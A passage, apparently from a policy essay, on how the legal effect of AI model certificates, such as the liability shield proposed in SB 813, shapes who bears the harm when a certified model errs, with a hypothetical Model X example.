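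The harm from a wrong certificate also depends on its legal effect. If the certificate only informs buyers, a mistake means that they lose some money and the issuer loses some reputation. If it protects the developer from lawsuits, as SB 813 proposed, part of the loss falls on injured people who never chose the model or read the certificate. A legislature could limit this protection to the tasks, version and harness on the certificate, and end it when the certificate expires. The developer of Model X would then have a defence if the model misread the date on an English invoice, but not if the model paid a fraudster.
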